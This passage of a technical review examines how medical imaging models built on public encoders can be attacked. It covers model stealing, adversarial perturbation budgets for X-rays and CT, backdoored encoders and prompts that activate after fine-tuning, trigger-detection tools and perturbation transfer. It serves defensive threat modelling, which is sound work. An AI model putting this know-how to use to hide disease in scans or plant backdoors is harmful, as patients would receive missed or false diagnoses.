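An attacker who can query the device may use its answers to train a copy, then run white-box attacks on the copy. Knowing the base model makes this much easier, at least for models adapted with LoRA. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, simulated an attacker who knows only the names of the victim's classes. A language model writes image descriptions for each class, an image generator produces pictures from them, and the victim model labels the pictures. The attacker then trains new LoRA matrices on a public base until the copy's answers are similar to the victim's.

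The victims were five classifiers of ordinary photographs, all adapted from the same public encoder. The attacker could make 10,000 queries. Wang and colleagues measured success as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. For example, a copy that classified 82.61% of indoor scenes correctly, against the victim's 85.52%, scored 96.6%. The results for the more selective of their two query strategies were:

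| Task | Copy built on the victim's base | Copy built on a different base |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 83.1% | 56.9% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 68.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 96.6% | 76.1% |
| Food | 88.5% | 48.9% |
| Flowers | 88.7% | 62.0% |

The paper's abstract implies that the 96.6% figure also holds for a different base, but the best result with that base was 76.1%. Knowing the base may not explain the whole gap. The alternative encoder was trained on a smaller image collection with a different method, so it may have been a worse starting point.

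Such an attacker moves from level 3 towards level 4 but does not reach it, because the copy imitates the victim's answers with different weights. Two models can agree on ordinary images and still react differently to perturbed ones. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether perturbations computed on the copy fool the victim. They also used no medical images, so how well the method would work on the triage product is unknown. An image generator that produces convincing pictures of birds may produce poor X-rays, though an attacker could submit public X-rays instead.

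A hospital employee who slipped 100 extra X-rays a day into the system would need 100 days to make 10,000 queries, and might well attract attention. A customer with a private installation could do it much faster. Hiding the scores helps only a little. When the bird classifier returned just its top answer, the accuracy of a copy built on the same base model fell from 75.4% to 67.0%. In the paper's trial defence, switching at random between two LoRA adapters weakened the copying but did not stop it.

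### Where someone could alter an image

Before a chest X-ray reaches the model, it usually goes from the scanner's workstation over the hospital network to an image archive, and often on through a routing server or a cloud service. The product then decodes, rescales and shrinks it. Some images come from outside the hospital, on a disc or through an upload portal. Anyone who controls one of these points could in principle change the pixels.

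Most of this traffic uses DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. Bortsova and colleagues note that it was designed before cybersecurity was a concern. They also cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. That is evidence of careless security, but it shows that outsiders could read images, and an attacker on the triage product must be able to change them. A threat model should therefore treat write access separately. For instance, if the scanner signed each image digitally and the archive verified the signature, the archive would detect a change made on the network but not one made on the scanner's workstation before signing.

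Where the attacker alters the image also affects how hard the attack is. If the product shrinks an X-ray from 2,500 pixels across to 448, each pixel in the model's input combines about 31 original ones. An attacker who alters the original file must compute a change that survives this averaging, while one who can alter the resized image does not. A test that perturbs the model's input directly therefore represents a more powerful attacker than one who can only alter files in the archive.

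### Would anyone do this?

Finlayson and colleagues argued that the US healthcare system gives people a reason and an opportunity to attack imaging models. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises their argument. In their hypothetical example, official guidelines require coverage of a procedure when a patient meets set criteria. If software judged one of those criteria from an image, a clinic that earns money from the procedure could gain by altering the image.

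Their technical points are about what gives attackers an opportunity. Hospitals take images in highly standardised ways, so a perturbation does not have to work across changes in lighting or position. Many medical models share a few architectures, so one attack may work on several products. When a case is borderline, an expert reviewing it later may be unable to say that the model was wrong.

*Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of eHealth research, adds that insurers may come to use such models to decide reimbursement claims worth billions of dollars. Healthcare fraud is common. *From expansion to intelligent governance* cites an estimate by the US National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association that fraudulent claims make up 3 to 10% of health spending. Bortsova and colleagues cite a global average of 6.19% for fraud and error together. Both figures cover every kind of fraud, so they don't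 show how much of it involves altered images.

The obvious objection is that someone who can alter an X-ray inside a hospital has easier options, such as entering a false diagnosis code, editing the report, swapping in another patient's X-ray or deleting the file. None of these requires a surrogate model or gradients. An outsider who only wants to cause damage could shut down the whole department with ransomware.

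The objection is convincing for sabotage but less so for fraud that has to pass an audit. A false code doesn't match the image on file, and a swapped X-ray may not match the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed X-ray still shows the right patient and looks unaltered, and the model's wrong answer looks like an ordinary software error. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that fraud through perturbations could be harder to detect than fraud through manipulated codes. They also considered attackers who paint signs of disease into or out of an image, but judged this less likely because the result is hard to make realistic.

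Both sides argue mainly from incentives. As evidence of the threat, Bortsova and colleagues cite fraud totals and data breaches, not a doctored image that fooled a product in clinical use. Incident reports would be a poor guide anyway, because a hospital that discovers a missed pneumothorax would probably record a software error, and would need the unaltered X-ray to detect the tampering.

A manufacturer can decide what to do without knowing how common such attacks are. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that every developer of a clinical product ask two questions:

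1. Might users have a motive, financial or otherwise, to manipulate the output?
2. Could they manipulate the input without anyone detecting it?

If both answers are yes, they recommend protective measures, especially when the output strongly affects clinical or financial decisions. Both answers are clearly yes for a retinal screening program in a private clinic, where a positive result leads an insurer to pay that clinic for treatment.

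The triage product is a weaker case because its output changes only the order of a reading list, and no payment depends on it. But a referring clinic that wants its patients seen sooner has some reason to raise their scores, and its staff handle the X-rays before uploading them. Only a saboteur would want to hide a pneumothorax, and a saboteur may not be a user. "Users" is therefore too narrow here, and a manufacturer should ask both questions about anyone who can access the images.

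### Setting the perturbation budget

An attacker who wants to escape notice must keep the change small, and how small depends on the type of image and who looks at it. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered and original images side by side at budgets from 0.01 to 0.06, on an intensity scale from −1 to 1. At 0.02, the changes were already subtly visible in chest X-rays but almost invisible in retinal photographs and pathology images. They used 0.02 for all three image types, which is 1% of the scale, or 2.55 grey levels out of 255.

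Much research on adversarial attacks uses a perturbation budget of 8/255, about three times as much. That may be fair for pathology, but a radiologist comparing an attacked chest X-ray with the original would probably see the difference.

Viewing the original and altered images side by side is a stricter test than clinical practice, because radiologists do not normally have an unaltered copy to compare. In the study by Bortsova and colleagues, the paper's first authors judged the images, not a panel of clinicians. The team also computed a numerical similarity index, but there is no accepted threshold at which a change becomes invisible. They concluded that the best method would be a blinded study with medical experts.

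A manufacturer could run a small detection test in which a radiologist views 100 X-rays on a diagnostic screen, half of them altered, and says which are altered. Someone who is guessing will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time. If the radiologist gets 75 right, the perturbation budget is too large for an attacker who needs to stay hidden. It would also help to ask what the radiologist would do about a suspicious image, because many people would blame slight graininess on the scanner.

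A budget that passes on one collection of images may fail on another. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a budget of 20, apparently out of 255, and described the altered images of colon tissue as almost indistinguishable from the originals. They reported "clear visual perturbations" when they added the same pattern to a different collection of tumour images. The observer study should therefore use images from the hospitals where the product will run.

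#### Converting a budget for CT

CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Screens cannot show the full range clearly, so radiologists look at a *window*, a narrower range that the software spreads from black to white. Developers do something similar when they prepare CT images for a model. If a product maps a range of $R$ Hounsfield units onto the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of ε grey levels corresponds to

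$$\varepsilon_{\text{HU}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{255} \times R$$

With a 400-unit window, a common choice for soft tissue, a budget of 8/255 is about 13 Hounsfield units (8/255 × 400). For a product that takes in a range of 4,096 units, the same budget is about 129 Hounsfield units.

A radiologist using the 400-unit window would easily see a change of 129 units, which is 82 of the 255 grey levels, or almost a third of the way from black to white. A change of 13 units on the 4,096-unit scale is only 0.8 of a grey level, so a tester who stored the altered image in whole grey levels would lose most of the perturbation's detail.

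It is better to set the budget in Hounsfield units first and then convert it to the model's scale. The budget should be based on the narrowest window clinicians use for the task. Radiologists often view the brain in a window of about 80 units, where a change of 13 units covers 40 grey levels and would be easy to see.

#### A threat model for the triage product

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goals | Lower the score of an X-ray with a pneumothorax below 0.5; separately, raise the score of one without to 0.5 or more |
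| Access | The attacker can replace a file between the archive and the product, once per patient, but cannot change the software |
| Knowledge | Level 2 as the likeliest attacker, level 4 as the worst case |
| Budget | 2.55 grey levels out of 255 until an observer study gives a better figure, with results at larger budgets too |

If the manufacturer sells the product to customers who run it on their own computers, level 3 belongs in the table too.

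### Tampering with the base model itself

The four levels assume that the base model works as its publisher describes. An attacker could instead publish a base model with a backdoor that a chosen trigger activates. The attacker must still get the trigger into images at the hospital, so write access matters here too. But the attacker does not need to know the device's weights, and one compromised encoder could end up in many products.

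Fine-tuning often erases a backdoor because the new training overwrites it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. The published encoder does not respond to the trigger until a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The attacker has no control over the developer's data or training, but has to guess the type of task and the answer to force, and needs some images of a similar kind. The trigger is a fixed pattern with a budget of 8/255.

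The clearest result comes from satellite images. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards. The fine-tuned model classified 92.87% of clean images correctly, so a normal accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

Jin and colleagues also ran the attack on pathology images of lymph nodes, with "no tumour" as the forced answer. For CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, trigger success rose from 12.9% to 73.3%. The higher figure overstates how often the attack hid a tumour, because it counts every triggered image that the model called tumour-free, including the roughly half that had no tumour. If the model labelled all of those correctly, it missed the tumour in about 46% of the triggered images that had one.

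The researchers also report a stricter measure, which counts only images where the model's answer flips. On images from a hospital that had not supplied fine-tuning data, the trigger flipped the model's answer on 71.8% of tumour images with ResNet-50 and 40.5% with DINOv2. RAD-DINO derives from DINOv2, but the researchers poisoned their own copy of DINOv2, so the result is not evidence that the file Meta published is poisoned.

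A poisoned encoder does not threaten every product built on it. When the researchers prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the flip rate fell from 45.2% to 0.04%. For a chest X-ray encoder, however, an attacker can easily guess the likely tasks. Almost all the experiments used full fine-tuning. The single LoRA run, on house numbers, had a trigger success rate of 55%, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a medical model adapted with LoRA.

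#### Backdoors in small add-on files

*BAPLE++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies medical models whose base weights never change. A model like CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. In *prompt learning*, the developer freezes the model and trains a short string of numbers, the prompt, that replaces part of the description. Prompts are small and easy to share. The attacker in this study either offers to train a prompt for a customer or uploads one to a public repository.

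The experiments covered four medical models, three chest X-ray datasets and three pathology datasets, with 32 training images per class. The backdoor worked on 82% to almost 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed close to that of a prompt without the backdoor, but in one X-ray test it dropped from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a careful buyer might notice. The trigger combined noise of up to 8/255 with a fixed 24-by-24-pixel patch in a corner. The patch may be easier to spot than the noise, so these are not success rates for a purely invisible trigger.

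Some of the backdoors also worked on a model they weren't trained on. Prompts and triggers trained on MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but those trained on BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Khan and colleagues proposed a repair that trains a new prompt on a small clean dataset and pushes it away from the suspect prompt. In the best case, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%, but in the worst case the rate was still 66.6%. They have not yet tested the repair against attackers who know about it.

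### What hashes and provenance records prove

A matching cryptographic hash shows that two files are identical. If the developer's download matches a hash that the publisher announced through a separate channel, nobody swapped or damaged the file on the way. A hash from the same web page as the file is weaker evidence, because an intruder could have replaced both.

A hash cannot show that the original file was safe. In the attack Jin and colleagues describe, the publisher is the attacker, so the poisoned encoder's hash would match. With a poisoned prompt, the base model's hash would also match, because the attacker never altered the model. Developers should therefore record hashes for every file that affects the answer, including prompts, LoRA matrices and preprocessing code.

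A provenance record lists where each file came from, who trained it, on what data, and what happened to it afterwards. It is only as reliable as the people who wrote it, and for a product built on RAD-DINO it will have gaps, because RAD-DINO is itself built on DINOv2, whose training images are not public. The record is most useful when someone discovers a backdoor in a public encoder, because the manufacturer can then tell within minutes which of its products use that encoder.

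The record also has to show that the device's model was built from the public file. If fine-tuning has changed the encoder's weights, they no longer match that file, so the manufacturer needs to keep the original file, its hash and the training settings.

Testing is still necessary, and its timing matters. A tester who tried the trigger on the satellite encoder only before fine-tuning would have seen it work on about one image in 10,000, and a real tester would not have the trigger. Two tools that search for hidden triggers, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, flagged none of five poisoned ResNet-50 encoders before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five but identified the wrong classes, and DECREE again flagged none. A third tool, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five poisoned CLIP models and reduced trigger success to 2.15% with little loss of accuracy. It works only on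 CLIP, and Jin and colleagues did not try it on MedSigLIP, a related type of model.

A backdoor can also return after an apparent repair. Removing rarely active parts of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 model cut trigger success from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean images to recover the accuracy raised trigger success again, to 48%.

A standard white-box attack on the adapted model will not reveal whether it has a backdoor, because such attacks usually succeed on undefended networks with or without one. The manufacturer should run trigger-search tools on the model after the last round of training and again after each update. For encoders outside the CLIP family, failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

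## Why perturbations made on the base model can work on the adapted model

A level 1 attacker has only the triage product's public encoder, but that may be enough to attack the product. The output layer receives only the encoder's features, so a perturbation that badly distorts those features gives the layer wrong inputs, whatever disease the developer trained it to find. Whether the perturbation works on the finished product depends on how much the developer's training changed the encoder's response to it. Researchers have studied this mainly on ordinary photographs, and their figures may not hold for X-rays.

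### Attacking features instead of answers

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, push an image's features away from their clean values. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ and $\mu$ for the average features of a set of training images, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta} \; \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\mu,\;\phi(x)-\mu\big)$$

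The cosine is 1 when the perturbed and clean features point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Subtracting the average matters because some encoders give all images a large common component, which would make any two images look similar. The attacker solves the problem with PGD and needs no labels.

Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 steps, with a limit of 8 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. They set the overall strength to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 grey levels. The triage product's threat model also has a budget of 2.55 grey levels, but that budget is a limit on every pixel, whereas Pulfer and colleagues allowed individual pixels to change by up to 8.

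They first tried the attack on a small, unmodified DINOv2 encoder with a classifier for everyday objects on top. The encoder is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and computes a set of features for each patch and another, the class token, for the whole image. The classifier was right on 96.3% of clean images and 0.1% of images whose patch features they had attacked. PGD with full knowledge of the classifier reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 0.0%. A heavy blur reduced it only to 94.5%.

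The same perturbations also ruined the output of a segmentation model built on that encoder. But an attack computed specifically against the segmentation model still left the classifier right 40.6% of the time. An attacker who wants to mislead several products built on one encoder may therefore do better with perturbations that don't target any product's specific task.

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked the final features together with the last layer's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. They needed a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Without using labels, they fooled a standard image classifier on 98.4% of images, compared with 99.9% for PGD with labels. Attacking attention did more damage to depth estimates and captions, while attacking the final features did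 more damage to classification. A tester might therefore attack a different target in a product that outlines organs than in one that scores a disease.

### What survives adaptation

These successes are against encoders that nobody had adapted. For an adapted encoder, a first-order approximation shows what the attacker can still count on. For a small perturbation, the features shift by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the encoder's *Jacobian*, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. If $J'$ is the adapted encoder's Jacobian, the shift inside the device is

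$$J'\delta = J\delta + (J'-J)\delta$$

The attacker can compute $J\delta$ from the public file but cannot see the other term, which comes from adaptation. If that term is small, the features in the device shift almost exactly as they do in the base model.

The shift also has to change the decision. Let $w$ be the output layer's weights and $z$ the raw score of a diseased image, with $z > 0$ corresponding to a probability above 0.5. The device misses the disease only if

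$$w \cdot J'\delta < -z$$

so $z$ is the margin that the attack has to overcome.

Small invented numbers show how the terms interact. Take an image with three pixels, an encoder with two features and this Jacobian:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The clean features, with the average subtracted, are (0.3, 0.2), and the output weights are (2, −1). The score is 2(0.3) − 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation that turns the features furthest from their clean direction is $\delta = (-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$. It shifts the features by $J\delta = (-0.4, 0.2)$.

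Suppose that adaptation adds the following matrix to $J$, either in full or at a tenth of its size:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To keep the comparison simple, the output weights and the clean score stay the same in all three cases.

| Encoder | Feature shift | Change in score | New score | Probability |
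|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ($J$) | (−0.40, 0.20) | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| Slightly changed ($J + 0.1D$) | (−0.37, 0.185) | −0.925 | −0.525 | 0.37 |
| Heavily changed ($J + D$) | (−0.10, 0.05) | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The attack works on the unchanged and slightly changed encoders but fails on the heavily changed one, which still reports the disease.

The heavily changed model is still vulnerable. Someone with its weights could darken all three pixels by 0.1, which would lower the score by 0.45, to −0.05, and make the model miss the disease. The perturbation from the base model failed because it was computed for a different Jacobian. A manufacturer that tests only with perturbations from the public encoder could mistake that failure for robustness.

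A large feature shift can also be harmless. In the example, a shift in the direction (1, 2) doesn't change the output layer's score, because 2(1) − 1(2) = 0. The opposite perturbation, $-\delta$, moves the features just as far as $\delta$ but raises the score to 1.4. The direction of the shift matters more for the triage product than for the classifiers in these studies. Those classifiers have many categories, so almost any large shift leads to a wrong answer, but an attacker who wants to hide a pneumothorax from the triage product must lower the score.

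#### Why low rank is not the same as small

LoRA's added matrices can change the encoder substantially despite their low rank. The size of the change depends on the numbers in the matrices and on the scaling factor, and the rank does not limit either. For example, $D$ has rank 1, the lowest possible, and removes three quarters of the feature shift. A tenth of $D$ has the same rank but removes only 7.5%.

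The rank of a LoRA update limits how many input directions it can affect. With rank 8 and 768 inputs, an adapted layer responds differently from the original only to the part of its input that lies along eight directions. On average, that part holds about 1% of a random input's squared length (8/768), so the layer would treat most of the input as before. However, adversarial perturbations are not random, and the trained update may affect exactly the directions they use. The changes can also accumulate across the many adapted layers of a deep encoder. Low rank is therefore a reason to expect perturbations to transfer, but a tester still has to measure whether they do.

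A linear probe uses the base model's encoder unchanged, so a perturbation of any size shifts the features identically in both models. The shift can therefore be computed exactly from the base model, and only the output layer can prevent an error.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

Pulfer and colleagues measured how adaptation affected three encoders. Besides DINOv2, they used MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and MSN, which learned to give a partly hidden image the same features as the whole one. They adapted each encoder to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. The LoRA matrices had rank 8 and changed only the matrices that compute queries and values in each attention layer.

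They then computed perturbations on the original encoders and applied them to the adapted models. One attack targeted the features, and the other targeted the labels, using an output layer trained on the unchanged encoder, as a level 2 attacker could. The table gives accuracy on perturbed images from ten ImageNet categories, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Encoder | Attack target | Unchanged encoder | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
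|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2 | Labels | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Features | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | Labels | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Features | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | Labels | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that LoRA does not protect a model from attacks computed on the public base model, and that full fine-tuning greatly reduces the effect of these attacks. The figures support both conclusions. LoRA weakened the feature attack a little and the label attack hardly at all. Training an output layer takes little compute, so an attacker targeting a LoRA product has good reason to do it.

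It is harder to say how much full fine-tuning protected the models, because the paper does not report the adapted models' accuracy on clean images. The unchanged encoders reached 90.5% (DINOv2), 71.5% (MAE) and 85.8% (MSN) on clean images. The fully fine-tuned MAE model reached 87.3% under attack, which is higher than the unchanged MAE encoder's accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning must therefore have improved it considerably, but how much accuracy it lost to the attack is unknown. If the fully fine-tuned MSN model was right on 98% of clean images, for example, the label attack lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points. That would be a serious loss for a medical device, even though the attack was far less effective than on the LoRA version.

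This comparison also used a plain attack. In a separate test, Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on one encoder, iBOT, and applied them to others, at a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 grey levels. With plain PGD on the features, a DINOv2 classifier still classified 85.5% of images correctly. Accuracy fell to 39.2% with SIA, which randomly transforms blocks of the image during the attack so that the perturbation depends less on one model's details. They reported SIA only for transfer between different encoders. A fully fine-tuned encoder probably has more in common with its own base than DINOv2 has with iBOT, so a stronger attack might well do better than the results in the last column of the table.

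### Earlier evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses

*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) showed that universal perturbations computed on a base model can make models fully fine-tuned from it fail. Ban and Dong tested the perturbations on models fine-tuned for ten different tasks, without using any knowledge of those tasks to compute them. They designed the perturbations to produce unusually strong activations in the encoder's first layers, because they had found that fine-tuning changes those layers least. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which are useful for almost any kind of image.

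With a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned models misclassified an average of 72.2% of images with a ResNet-101 encoder, 77.8% with ResNet-50 and 95.3% with MAE. Ban and Dong call this the attack success rate, but it includes images that the model would have misclassified without the perturbation. The rates also varied widely by type of image. With ResNet-101, the error rate was 95.0% for pet breeds but 11.4% for house numbers.

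*ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) compared models fine-tuned from an ImageNet encoder with models of the same design trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, both models classified about 95% of clean images correctly. Under a white-box PGD attack, accuracy fell to 57.3% for the model trained from scratch and 1.3% for the fine-tuned model.

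These white-box results do not measure transfer, but two other findings are directly relevant to it. A universal perturbation computed on the base model clearly harmed the fine-tuned models but barely affected those trained from scratch. For most of the datasets, the fine-tuned model's features also resembled the base model's more than the features of the model trained from scratch did. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning left $J'$ close to $J$.

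The PGD results are not a good reason for a manufacturer to avoid public encoders and train from scratch, because much of the apparent advantage of doing so came from using a weak attack. Zhang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. On pet breeds, accuracy fell from 40.2% under PGD to 5.6% under AutoAttack for the model trained from scratch, and from 15.7% to 1.0% for the fine-tuned model. On flowers, the fine-tuned model had 11.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 3.5% for the model trained from scratch.

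Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models tended to lose more accuracy under attack the more their images differed from ImageNet. X-rays differ greatly from ImageNet, which is worrying for products built on general encoders. But the pattern comes from seven datasets, none of them medical.

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 published systems built on CLIP encoders, for segmentation, object detection, captioning and answering questions about images. The attack targeted the features of every layer, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One segmentation model, SAN, scored 54.1 on clean images and 6.1 on perturbed ones, where 100 means the predicted regions match the true ones exactly. Question-answering systems were less affected, keeping about 67% of their clean accuracy on average, perhaps because they can often guess an answer from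 the wording of the question.

### Why the results differ

The results differ most for the fully fine-tuned MAE encoder, which was almost useless under Ban and Dong's attack but mostly correct under Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack.

| | Ban and Dong | Pulfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers attacked | First layers | Final features |
| Strength, in grey levels out of 255 | Up to 12.75 per pixel | 2.55 root mean square |
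| Perturbation | One pattern for all images | Computed for each image |
| Fine-tuned on | Ten smaller datasets | ImageNet |
| Error rate under attack | 95.3% | 12.7% |

The budget probably explains a good part of the gap. To first order, the feature shift grows in proportion to the perturbation, so a larger budget can make up for what adaptation removes. In the three-pixel example, doubling ε to 0.2 lowers the heavily changed model's score by 0.5, more than its margin of 0.4, and the model misses the disease. Ban and Dong's limit is five times the 2.55 grey levels at which Bortsova and colleagues could see changes in chest X-rays. Ban and Dong's error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work if it had to fool a radiologist as well as the model.

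But the budget cannot be the whole explanation, because Ban and Dong found that attacks with the same budget caused different error rates on the same fine-tuned models. With MAE, a standard universal perturbation, computed to change the base model's answers, led to an average error rate of 55.2%, while the basic version of their first-layer attack led to 94.0%. With ResNet-101, the rates were 43.9% and 66.9%.

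On ImageNet, before fine-tuning, the order was reversed. The standard perturbation fooled the ResNet-101 base model on 88.1% of images, while the first-layer attack fooled it on only 37.4%. The attack that works best on the base model may therefore be a poor choice for testing the adapted model. Ban and Dong argue that the first-layer attack remains effective on images from a new task because it pushes in much the same direction for every image, while the standard attack depends on details of the original images and categories.

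Pulfer and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that attacking the last layer worked best. Attacking the last layer's patch features left an accuracy of 0.1%, against 49.9% for the first layer. But they compared layers on an unchanged DINOv2 encoder, whose output layer takes the last layer's features directly as input. Both findings make sense if the best layer to attack depends on the adaptation. The last layer is best for a linear probe, but an early layer may be better after full fine-tuning, which changes the later layers most.

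A tester who is unsure which layer to attack can attack them all at once, as Hu and colleagues did. They computed perturbations on a large CLIP encoder and applied them to a segmentation model built on a smaller encoder of the same design. The segmentation model's score fell from 46.2 to 4.4 when they attacked every layer, to 16.9 with only the last layer, and to 26.3 with a single middle layer. Their attack also used random resizing, without which the all-layer attack lowered the score only to 28.7. Random resizing is useful for testing the triage product, which shrinks X-rays before analysing them. Pulfer and colleagues did not use it in their main experiments and acknowledge that resizing weakens their attack.

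Differences in the attack may also explain why studies disagree about transfer between related but not identical encoders. Silva and colleagues attacked only the last layer of a CLIP encoder and found almost no effect on three other models, which had failure rates between 2% and 6% when matching images to captions. Hu and colleagues found strong transfer even between CLIP encoders of different designs. Their attack with a CLIP surrogate lowered one target's score from 46.2 to 4.2, but the score fell only to 24.4 when they used a surrogate with the same design that had been trained to classify ImageNet. For these attacks, shared training mattered more than shared architecture. An attacker who knows which family of encoders a product uses, but not which size, may therefore still have a good surrogate.

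The evidence on the amount of fine-tuning is the weakest. Ban and Dong tracked one model during fine-tuning on a dataset of everyday objects. After five passes through the training data, its accuracy was 95.4% on clean images and 55.0% on perturbed ones. By the nineteenth pass, accuracy on clean images had risen by 1.6 percentage points, but accuracy on perturbed images had dropped to 29.0%, so longer training made this model more vulnerable. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, far more than most developers of medical products have. Their encoders may therefore have moved further from the originals than a typical device's encoder would. Neither study varied the learning rate while keeping the attack the same, so the effect of the amount of change alone is still unknown.

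This is a particular problem for medical products. With an encoder learning rate as small as the one Li and colleagues used for chest X-rays, $J'$ may well stay close to $J$, and transfer could look more like the LoRA column than the last column. The manufacturer has both encoders, so it can check this by computing a perturbation on the public one, running the clean and perturbed X-rays through both, and comparing the two feature shifts.

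## Measured transfer in medical images

Besides comparing the feature shifts in its own two encoders, the manufacturer of the triage product can look at what happened when researchers attacked real medical images. Their results range from almost no effect to a complete reversal of the model's ranking. Much of this range comes from what each team let the attacker use. Some attackers had the target's own encoder, some had a separate model fine-tuned from the same starting weights, and some had the target's own weights but no medical images.

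### Public pathology encoders used unchanged

A linear probe should be the easiest product to attack from the base model, because its encoder is the unmodified public model. Wang and colleagues tested their universal perturbation for UNI2-h on linear probes. They froze seven public pathology encoders and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features to sort images of bowel tissue into nine types, including fat, mucus and tumour. They then computed a single perturbation on UNI2-h from 900 images, which took about 13 minutes on one graphics card, and added it to test images from other patients.

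| Encoder under attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the UNI2-h pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Random guessing among nine types would be right about 11% of the time, so the classifier on UNI2-h did little better than chance. A level 1 attacker who had downloaded the right encoder could reduce a linear probe to near-chance accuracy. The pattern also causes serious errors with Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath, even though the attacker has the wrong encoder, trained on different data.

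The pattern also worked on convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters. On a collection of lung and colon images, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.9% for one such network, KimiaNet, and from 83.1% to 20.0% for another, CSCO. The accuracy of CONCH, a pathology encoder trained on images paired with text, fell less, from 95.6% to 78.9%. A manufacturer that hides the name of its pathology encoder may therefore gain some protection, but cannot tell in advance how much.

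Random noise within the same limit of 20 grey levels barely changed the accuracy of any encoder. The noise was somewhat weaker than the pattern, because Wang and colleagues drew it uniformly from −20 to 20, a root-mean-square change of about 11.5, whereas the pattern changes many pixels by the full 20 levels. This difference is unlikely to explain a fall of 85 percentage points, but shuffling the pattern's pixels would have been a fairer control.

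Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the pattern transfers between encoders. It has faint grid lines that match the 14-pixel squares into which these vision transformers divide an image. It also has dark specks that resemble cell nuclei, which pathology encoders all rely on heavily. The grid cannot explain the damage to convolutional networks, which do not divide images this way, so the specks may matter more. Chest X-rays show no nuclei, so the pathology figures are a poor guide to how well perturbations would transfer between X-ray encoders. They are more relevant to attacks on a linear probe that uses the encoder the attacker has.

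At each step, the team applied the pattern to only about half of the image, chosen at random, and ignored gradients that pass through the encoder's attention. These two measures made the pattern less harmful to UNI2-h but more harmful to the other encoders. A tester who knows which encoder the product uses could get a stronger attack by leaving out both measures.

An attacker targeting one patient doesn't need a universal pattern. When Wang and colleagues used the correct labels and the classifier's own gradient to compute a separate perturbation for each image, accuracy on UNI2-h fell to 0.0%. The same perturbations were almost useless on other images, where accuracy was still 95.0%. In the triage product's threat model, the attacker replaces one patient's file and can compute a perturbation for that X-ray alone, so a test with a universal pattern would understate the risk.

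### From tissue samples to whole slides

Pathology products usually analyse a whole slide, which software cuts into many small tiles. Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, which answers questions about slides, using CONCH to compute the features of each tile and a language model to write the answer. They computed a new pattern on CONCH itself and added it to the tiles.

Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, and the loss was larger on some questions. Accuracy on oestrogen receptor status, which helps doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, and accuracy on progesterone receptor status fell from 70.4% to 61.2%.

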